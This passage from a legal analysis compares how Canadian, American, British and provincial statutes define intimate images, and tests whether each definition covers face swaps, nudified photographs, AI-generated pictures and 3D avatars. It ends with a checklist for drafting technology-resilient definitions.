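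Sobel's comparisons include bans on flag burning and on written sexual fantasies about real people. The First Amendment generally protects both kinds of expression, however disturbing they are. The written fantasy is the harder comparison because it concerns an identifiable person, can be deeply offensive and, like a labelled deepfake, does not claim that anything happened. Sobel still believes that the laws are right to target such deepfakes, but he objects that legislators and judges have not defended the laws for what they are.

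The best defence of a statute that drops the link to reality is that a picture can injure the person it shows even if it doesn't record a real event. The Court of Special Appeals of Maryland accepted this argument for images of children in *Brasse v. State* (2025). Maryland prohibits possessing a computer-generated sexual image that is "indistinguishable from an actual and identifiable child". Douglas Brasse argued that the law was unconstitutional on its face because it covered images that involved no real child. The court disagreed, reading the statute and its history as limited to real children. It held that the First Amendment does not protect a morphed image or deepfake using a child's actual face, because the image exposes that child to reputational and emotional harm.

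The court read the statute as requiring a child who exists, although the definition does not make that limit obvious. An image qualifies if "an ordinary person would conclude" that it shows an actual and identifiable minor, and an ordinary person could conclude that about a child invented by software. The court's reading therefore restored a link to reality in a test based on appearance. The case is also limited as authority on deepfakes, because prosecutors did not allege that any of Brasse's videos were computer-generated, and he was challenging how the law might affect other people.

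Two academic arguments support the court's reasoning. *Changing Faces*, an article on morphed images, accepts that making such an image usually does not harm the child, and bases the case for a ban on the harm caused when people share it. Goodyear (2026) argues that the injury to a depicted person's dignity can justify limits on distributing deepfakes without violating the First Amendment. Both arguments explain why Anna can object when somebody circulates a picture of her, but they give less reason to punish a person who makes one and doesn't share it. They also don't explain why a written fantasy should be treated differently, unless a picture does something that words do not.

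Goudsmit Samaritter's defence of the Amsterdam ruling may explain how a convincing picture differs from a story, because viewers of the picture say they saw the person and readers of the story do not. The defence is strongest for images that viewers could take for real and weaker for prominently labelled ones, the case Sobel emphasises.

### How Canada defends its new definition

Canadian courts review bans on expression differently from American courts. An American court often decides first whether the speech belongs to an unprotected category, such as obscenity. If it does not, a ban must usually be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects a wide range of expression, but section 1 allows limits that the government can show to be reasonable and "demonstrably justified" in a free and democratic society. Canadian prosecutors can therefore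 accept that a generated picture is expression and defend the ban as a justified limit, without having to argue that the picture is a record.

In its Charter Statement on the 2026 reforms, *Bill C-16* (2026), the Department of Justice Canada accepts that the extended intimate-image offence limits freedom of expression. It justifies the limit by arguing that sharing a deepfake harms the victim in a similar way to sharing a real intimate image. It calls the new definition "carefully tailored" because the definition excludes fictitious people and pictures that viewers are unlikely to mistake for real ones, and it notes that the existing defence for conduct that serves the public good still applies. A month earlier, privacylawyer.ca had said that the definition could have been broader but that Parliament had to be mindful of freedom of expression.

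The offence covers only pictures of identifiable people, which is easy to defend because it means that every offence has a victim. It also covers only convincing pictures, and this limit fits the harm less well. If Sobel is right that these images injure people whether or not anyone believes them, a crude or obviously fake picture can be harmful too, and Parliament has left it out. That omission would count against the definition only if a court demanded a perfect match between the offence and the harm. It also helps the government, because the offence restricts less expression than it would if it covered those pictures.

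The statement says that it is not a legal opinion, and it offers no evidence that the two harms are similar. It also addresses the bill as the government tabled it. The department defended another offence in the same bill, distributing realistic images of bestiality, by arguing that such material lies far from the core of free expression, so limits on it are easier to justify. It did not make this argument about sexual deepfakes, though prosecutors presumably could. No Canadian court appears to have ruled yet on a Charter challenge to the new definition.

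## Which ways of drafting a definition survive new capabilities?

Canada's 2026 definition will have to work for software that doesn't exist yet. Earlier legislators had the same problem, and some of their definitions have lasted much better than others. The simplest way to compare them is to apply them all to the same pictures.

The table applies nine definitions to six cases. Four are familiar: a real nude photograph of Anna, a pornographic picture with her face swapped in, a nudified photograph, and a picture generated from her name. The fifth is a realistic picture of her naked on the moon. The sixth is a 3D avatar of her naked body that a user can pose and view from any angle.

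Both Colorado definitions and the 1994 British one come from laws about images of children, so the table applies only their words about how an image is made or how it looks. It also assumes that the fakes are well made, viewers would recognise Anna, and the pictures meet any other conditions, such as privacy.

| Definition | Camera photograph | Face swap | Nudified photograph | Generated from her name | On the moon | 3D avatar |
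|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2014: "visual recording of a person made by any means" | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Colorado, 1998: "digitally reproduced" | Yes | Probably not | No | No | No | No |
| British Columbia, 2023: "altered in any way" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes, if someone altered a photograph | Unclear |
| UK, 1994: "appears to be a photograph" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |
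| Manitoba, 2024: "in a reasonably convincing manner" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Only if recorded or streamed |
| Colorado, 2025: "realistic visual depiction" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| United States, 2025: "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" | Separate offence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| England, 2025: "appears to be, or to include, a photograph or film" | Other offences | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |
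| Canada, 2026: "likely to be mistaken for a visual recording" | Yes, under the older wording | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |

### Words that still need a camera

The people who drafted the first two definitions expected technology to change, but they were preparing for new cameras and copiers. Phrases such as "by any means" and "digitally" don't help when a picture doesn't record an event or copy an original, because the definitions still use the words "recording" and "reproduced".

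Most of the "no" answers in those rows come from the rulings in Ontario, Nova Scotia and Colorado. The others follow from those rulings, because a picture generated from a name is even less connected to reality than a nudified photograph. The Colorado judges did not consider a face placed on another real person's body, but they thought a reproduction had to be faithful to its source, and that requirement would probably exclude such an image too.

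British Columbia's *Intimate Images Protection Act* (2023) covers altered images and has no realism test. In *AQ v. BT* (2025), the province's Civil Resolution Tribunal applied it to a picture of a trans woman that an anti-trans activist had shared, altered to show her head on a masculine body. The tribunal awarded her $5,000, the most it could, although it thought the picture "relatively benign" apart from its anti-trans context. It described the harm as an offence to her dignity, which did not depend on anyone believing the picture. The Act should therefore also cover an altered intimate image that puts someone on the moon.

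The picture generated from her name is harder to classify, because nobody altered anything to make it. Marck thinks it is unclear whether "altered" covers a picture with no identifiable original. She reports that the Uniform Law Conference of Canada, which drafts model statutes for the provinces, had recommended leaving out "wholly original content". That advice could matter in British Columbia, which based its definition on the Conference's model.

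In *IB v. AZ* (2025), a man had filed photographs of his former wife without her hijab in their family court case, which she said was equivalent to public nudity for her. The Civil Resolution Tribunal dismissed her claim, partly because the Conference's commentary had discussed a similar example and said that the model statute offered no remedy. A tribunal that relies this heavily on the Conference could also follow its advice about original content. However, the provincial government's guidance says that the Act covers AI-generated images. Anna might also argue that the generator had altered the photographs of her it was trained on, but that argument is weak because each training image has so little effect on the model.

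### What has to look real?

The other six definitions all depend partly on appearance, but they differ in what has to convince the viewer.

Under the 1994 wording in the *Interpretation* section of Britain's Protection of Children Act 1978, a court considers whether the image looks like a photograph, not whether the scene is plausible. A still from a science-fiction film looks like a photograph even though nobody thinks the spaceship is real, so the moon picture probably qualifies.

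The test has limits. In *Goodland v DPP*, discussed in Swan Turton's *Sticky tape doesn't make a pseudo-photograph*, a man had taped part of one photograph onto another. The appeal judges held that the result did not appear to be a photograph, although they thought a photocopy of it might have. Composites made on a computer don't raise this problem. The Public Defender Service's *Sentencing* describes *R v Jaycock*, a 2024 appeal about face-swapped images. The court had to decide the man's sentence, not whether the images were pseudo-photographs.

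The British rule on stored data was probably written for picture files, but it also covers an avatar, since a user can turn it into a lifelike still picture at any moment. A later amendment extended "photograph" to a tracing or other image "derived from the whole or part of a photograph". A traced drawing fails the appearance test because it does not look like a photograph, but the amendment covers it because it was made from one. The Act therefore has tests for both appearance and origin, and each covers material the other misses, which may be why wording more than thirty years old does so well in the table.

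The American test is stricter, because the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires the image to pass for an authentic one "when viewed as a whole". That includes the background, so the moon would probably put Anna's picture outside the Act.

Canada's Parliament heard a strong objection to realism tests of this kind before it passed the 2026 definition. Zaccour (2026), in *Recommended amendments regarding Bill C-16*, argued for the National Association of Women and the Law that the harm of a deepfake comes from using somebody's image to make sexual material, not from other people's belief that it is genuine. She gave the examples of a woman shown having sex in outer space or with an imaginary creature. She proposed dropping the realism requirement and keeping the condition that the woman be identifiable. If legislators were worried about criminalising cartoons, she suggested requiring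 only that the picture show the person's body "in a reasonably convincing manner". Unpublished's *As feds look to criminalize deepfakes, advocates want a way to erase* (2026) reports that the Canadian Bar Association also feared that the words "likely to be mistaken" would fail to cover some deepfakes.

Zaccour is right about the harm, but the gap may be smaller than she suggests. The Canadian text covers a depiction that viewers are likely to mistake for a visual recording "of that person". Since everybody knows that software can change a background, a viewer could realise that the moon was added and still think that Anna had posed naked for a camera. The picture would then meet the definition. The argument is weaker for the imaginary creature, because the sexual act itself could not have happened. It is not available under the American Act, because the depiction must be judged "as a whole".

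Manitoba's *The Intimate Image Protection Amendment Act* (2024) introduced something close to Zaccour's fallback. It covers an image that "in a reasonably convincing manner, falsely depicts an identifiable person". Marck reads this as requiring a realistic body, not a realistic setting, which is sensible, though the text does not say so. England's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* handles the problem more neatly, because an image need only appear "to include" a photograph of the person. A lifelike Anna on an absurd background should therefore qualify. As in the 1978 Act, "image" includes data that somebody could convert into one.

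The Canadian wording may also become less effective over time because whether viewers are "likely" to mistake a picture for a recording depends on their expectations, which are changing. If most people in ten years assume that any nude picture of a famous singer is generated, hardly anyone would mistake a flawless fake of Anna for a recording, and the offence would cover fewer pictures as the technology improved. The American and British tests are safer because a sceptical viewer can still agree that a picture looks exactly like a photograph. A Canadian court could reach the same result by considering only what the picture looks like and ignoring what viewers know about AI, but it would have to choose that reading.

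### Two-part definitions

Manitoba and Canada both define intimate images in two parts, one for real images and one for fakes. The main advantage is that each part can have its own conditions. Both definitions require an expectation of privacy for real images only. For fakes, Manitoba requires that it be reasonable to suspect the person would not have consented.

Manitoba's 2026 reform, *The Non-Consensual Distribution of Intimate Images Amendment Act*, also sets different identity conditions for real and fake images. It extends protection to real images in which nobody could recognise the person, but still requires an identifiable person for fakes. Marck explains why this makes sense. A photograph is connected to the woman in it because it records her body, whether or not anyone knows who she is. A generated picture is connected to her only by likeness.

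Canada's Parliament also kept a causal test where the event itself mattered. Under Justice Canada's text of the 2026 Act, the maximum sentence for sharing an intimate image rises from ten years to fourteen if the accused knew, or ought to have known, that the image was made during or just after an aggravated sexual assault on the person depicted. A generated picture of an assault that never happened cannot meet that condition.

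A definition with one part for recordings and another for fakes creates a problem when nobody can tell whether a picture is real. If Anna says she doesn't know whether a picture of her is a secret photograph or a fake, prosecutors cannot easily choose a part. They may be unable to prove the privacy conditions for a recording without knowing when somebody made it. The second part does not obviously apply either, because a viewer cannot "mistake" a genuine recording for a recording. Another offence in the same Act, on distributing images of bestiality, covers a representation that "is or is likely to be mistaken for" a recording, so a court can convict without deciding where the picture came from. Parliament could have added this wording as a third part of the intimate-image definition.

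A second difficulty is deciding when a retouched photograph becomes a fake, which was the prosecution's fingernail question in Halifax. In England, under the 2025 Act, modifying a photograph of a person does not count as creating a purported intimate image unless the result shows an intimate detail, or a person, that the original did not show. Repainting a fingernail in a nude photograph is therefore not an offence of creation, but adding a naked body to a photograph of a clothed person is. A court doesn't have to measure how much of the picture has changed.

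New categories can also make the meaning of older statutes less certain. A 2022 US federal law lets people sue over intimate images shared without their consent. According to NAAG, it is unsettled whether that law covers deepfakes, and the Take It Down Act supports arguments on both sides. Congress created a separate offence for digital forgeries and left the 2022 law unchanged, which suggests that the older law covers only real images. But it also defined a forgery as a kind of "intimate visual depiction", which suggests that the term already included fakes. Congress could have prevented the first argument by stating that the new Act does not affect the meaning of the old one.

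### "Including by means of artificial intelligence software"

Legislators often want a statute to mention the technology that worries them. While Canada's deepfake bill was in committee, members added "artificial intelligence software" to the definition. Tech Newsday's *Canada tightens proposed deepfake law to cover ‘nearly nude’ AI images* reports that this was meant to keep the law effective against modern tools. The text already covered anything made "by any electronic or mechanical means", so the addition probably changes nothing. It also does little harm, because it follows the word "including", so the general words will still apply if people stop using the phrase "artificial intelligence".

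Manitoba's list has a similar safeguard. After software, machine learning and artificial intelligence, it adds "or other means". Marck notes that the Act does not define artificial intelligence but thinks the surrounding words make a definition less necessary. A list without such an ending would be weaker, because the accused could argue that an ordinary photo editor is not AI, and prosecutors would have to find out which program made a picture.

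Manitoba's drafters were less careful with the noun. Their definition of a *fake* image begins with "any type of visual recording", the same words on which the prosecution failed in Halifax. The definition also says that software may have created the image, so a court would almost certainly treat "recording" as including generated pictures. The avatar is still in doubt, because a user who moves it around in a headset is not making or watching a recording. The 2026 amendments add live broadcasts and live streams to "visual recording", which would cover a session that somebody transmits to others. British Columbia's Act likewise covers an image "distributed through live transmission". Neither obviously covers sending somebody the avatar file.

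Colorado's 2025 amendment, as quoted in FindLaw's *In the Interest of Juvenile* (2025), covers a "realistic visual depiction" that somebody has "created, altered, or produced" by computer-generated means. That wording could describe an avatar as well as a picture. However, the depiction must show an identifiable child, "in whole or in part". Senator Rodriguez, the bill's sponsor, had been concerned about composites that combine parts of real children's pictures but can't be identified as any particular child. The words "in part" may cover some of those composites, but the requirement of an identifiable child seems to exclude the case he described.

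### Deeming provisions and functional tests

A legislature can also keep the old word and state that it includes the new thing. The 1978 Act does this by providing that a pseudo-photograph giving the impression of a child "shall be treated for all purposes of this Act as showing a child". A court then need not ask how old the person was, or whether there was a person. Tennessee's definition of "voice" does the same for simulated voices. Deeming provisions like these are clear and leave the rest of a statute undisturbed, but they cover only the problems the legislature has noticed. For example, a provision that treats a cloned voice as a voice does not cover a video that copies how somebody moves.

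British Columbia used a milder version for privacy. Its Act states, "for certainty", that a person may have a reasonable expectation of privacy in an altered image, and it requires the person who shared the image to prove there was none. These rules spare victims of altered images much of the argument that Judge Duffy had to work through in Halifax, but not all of it, because the definition still refers to "the time the recording was made".

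Functional tests, such as the American definition of an electronic signature, classify a thing by what it does. They can last a long time because they don't specify a technology and do state the human act that the law requires, which for a signature is a person's adoption of the mark.

Functional wording can be vague, as the argument over "nearly nude" shows. Manitoba's old Act covered only nude and sexual images, and in 2022 a court held that it did not cover 16 of the 21 images in one case, though they showed the woman partly undressed or in her underwear. Marck contrasts this with a British Columbia decision under the words "nearly nude". The woman's underwear in that case was no more revealing than many swimsuits, but the tribunal thought any viewer would see that the moment was private and sexual.

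Canada's House of Commons added the same words to its bill, although Rhéal Fortin, a Bloc Québécois member, objected that they lacked a precise legal definition. Zaccour wanted to go further and cover any position or context that people would reasonably interpret as sexual, because Grok users had been asking for pictures of women in transparent bikinis. Fortin's objection matters more for a criminal statute than for a civil one like British Columbia's, where the tribunal can award at most $5,000 in damages. Zaccour's example shows that a list of body parts can become outdated as quickly as a list of machines, because users learn to ask for whatever falls just outside it.

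### Leaving the update to someone else

Some statutes let a minister or regulator change the rules without a new Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act defined AI by a list of techniques that the Commission could have updated. The Act as adopted in 2024 replaced that list with a general description of what AI systems do, but the Commission kept the power to amend a separate list of high-risk uses. This seems the better arrangement, because new uses appear often and are easy to add one by one, while changing the basic definition would alter the obligations of everyone the Act covers at once.

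A minister's power to widen a word such as "recording" by regulation is less suitable for crimes, because people could go to prison for conduct that the legislature had never debated. British Columbia's Act lists many matters on which the cabinet may make regulations, including remedies, penalties and the age at which a minor may apply, but the definition of an intimate image is not among them.

Review clauses can force a legislature to reconsider a definition, provided they cover it. England's 2025 Act requires the government to publish a review within two years of February 2026, when the offence of creating a purported intimate image took effect. But the review need only cover the defence of reasonable excuse, so nobody has to report it if the words "appears to be" work badly.

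Manitoba is a more encouraging example. CKOM, a Canadian radio station, reports that lawyers in the province's Justice Department reviewed its Act and made ten recommendations. The 2026 amendments let people sue over a threat to share an image, which was one of those recommendations.

A legislature that is unsure what it wants can also suspend an old rule temporarily. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a company to relax specified state rules for a limited period. Utah has used these agreements to test AI that renews prescriptions, which the law otherwise reserves for licensed professionals. The legal definition of the professional stays the same, and the state learns how the software performs before deciding whether to rewrite the law. This works because the company asks for permission and the state can monitor it, so it would not help against people who make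 nude pictures of their classmates.

### Should statutes avoid naming technologies?

Lawyers call a rule "technology-neutral" if it does not depend on a particular technology. The usual argument for such rules is that they last longer. They also treat people alike, since it makes little difference to the person in a picture which program produced it.

Legal scholars have been more doubtful about technology-neutral drafting. Bert-Jaap Koops, in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), pointed out that making a law durable can conflict with legal certainty, because abstract words make it less clear what people may do. Chris Reed's *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007) showed that lawmakers use the phrase for several different aims and questioned whether neutrality is always achievable or desirable. Brad Greenberg, in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016), argued from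 copyright law that neutral wording makes courts apply rules to inventions the legislature never considered, with results it might not have wanted.

The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial voice", a phrase that still fits AI speech. The Act also defined an autodialler by its use of a "random or sequential number generator". In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that equipment without such a generator fell outside the definition, so companies could avoid it by dialling from stored lists. The first phrase describes a result, while the second describes a mechanism that went out of date, although it was the more precise of the two in 1991.

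Neutral wording did not keep the old Canadian offence up to date, because "by any means" was neutral only about devices. Whether a statute names a technology therefore seems to matter less than whether it requires material to have been made in a way that new technology makes unnecessary.

In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the Australian law professor Lyria Bennett Moses separates cases in which new technology makes a law uncertain from cases in which the law covers too much or too little, or has lost its purpose. The distinction is useful for the remaining problems because the remedies differ. If it is uncertain whether "call" covers a text message, a short clarification will do. A law that covers too little, like Canada's old definition, needs new content, which somebody has to choose.

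With broad wording, a drafter can make that choice by accident. A definition of "intimate image" as any picture of an identifiable person depicted as nude would cover every column in the table. It would also cover political cartoons and life drawings, and in the United States it would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. Some of the gaps in the table are therefore deliberate. A drafter who closes the moon gap should do so knowing that it raises the risk of a constitutional challenge.

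### A checklist for drafters

These questions apply to any word that assumes a causal history, including "signature", "witness" and "author" as well as "recording".

1. What past event does the word assume? For a signature it is a person's decision to accept a document.
2. Which of the statute's aims depend on that event? If the aim is proof, keep the causal word. If the aim is to prevent an injury that occurs without the event, a description of the result will serve better.
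3. Do other words bring the event back? "Reproduced", "her breasts" and "at the time of the recording" all did so.
4. If appearance is the test, what must look real, the whole scene or only the person? Does the answer depend on the thing itself or on what people currently believe about AI?
5. Once the event has gone, what connects the thing to a person? It may be a recognisable likeness, an instruction, or "the arrangements necessary" for a work, as in British copyright law. The connection should be one that somebody can prove, which is the difficulty with applying section 129 of England's Criminal Justice Act 2003 to a model trained on billions of sentences.
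6. Can a court apply the definition without knowing how the thing was made? "Is or appears to be" usually allows it.
7. Does every named technology follow "including", or come before "or other means"?
8. Which older statutes use the same word, and what will a court infer if they stay unchanged?
9. Who will review the definition itself, and when?
10. What does the definition do with something that nobody can make yet? An interactive avatar was a good test for wording about pictures. For "signature", a drafter might try an agent that signs on behalf of another agent, with no person informed until the following week.
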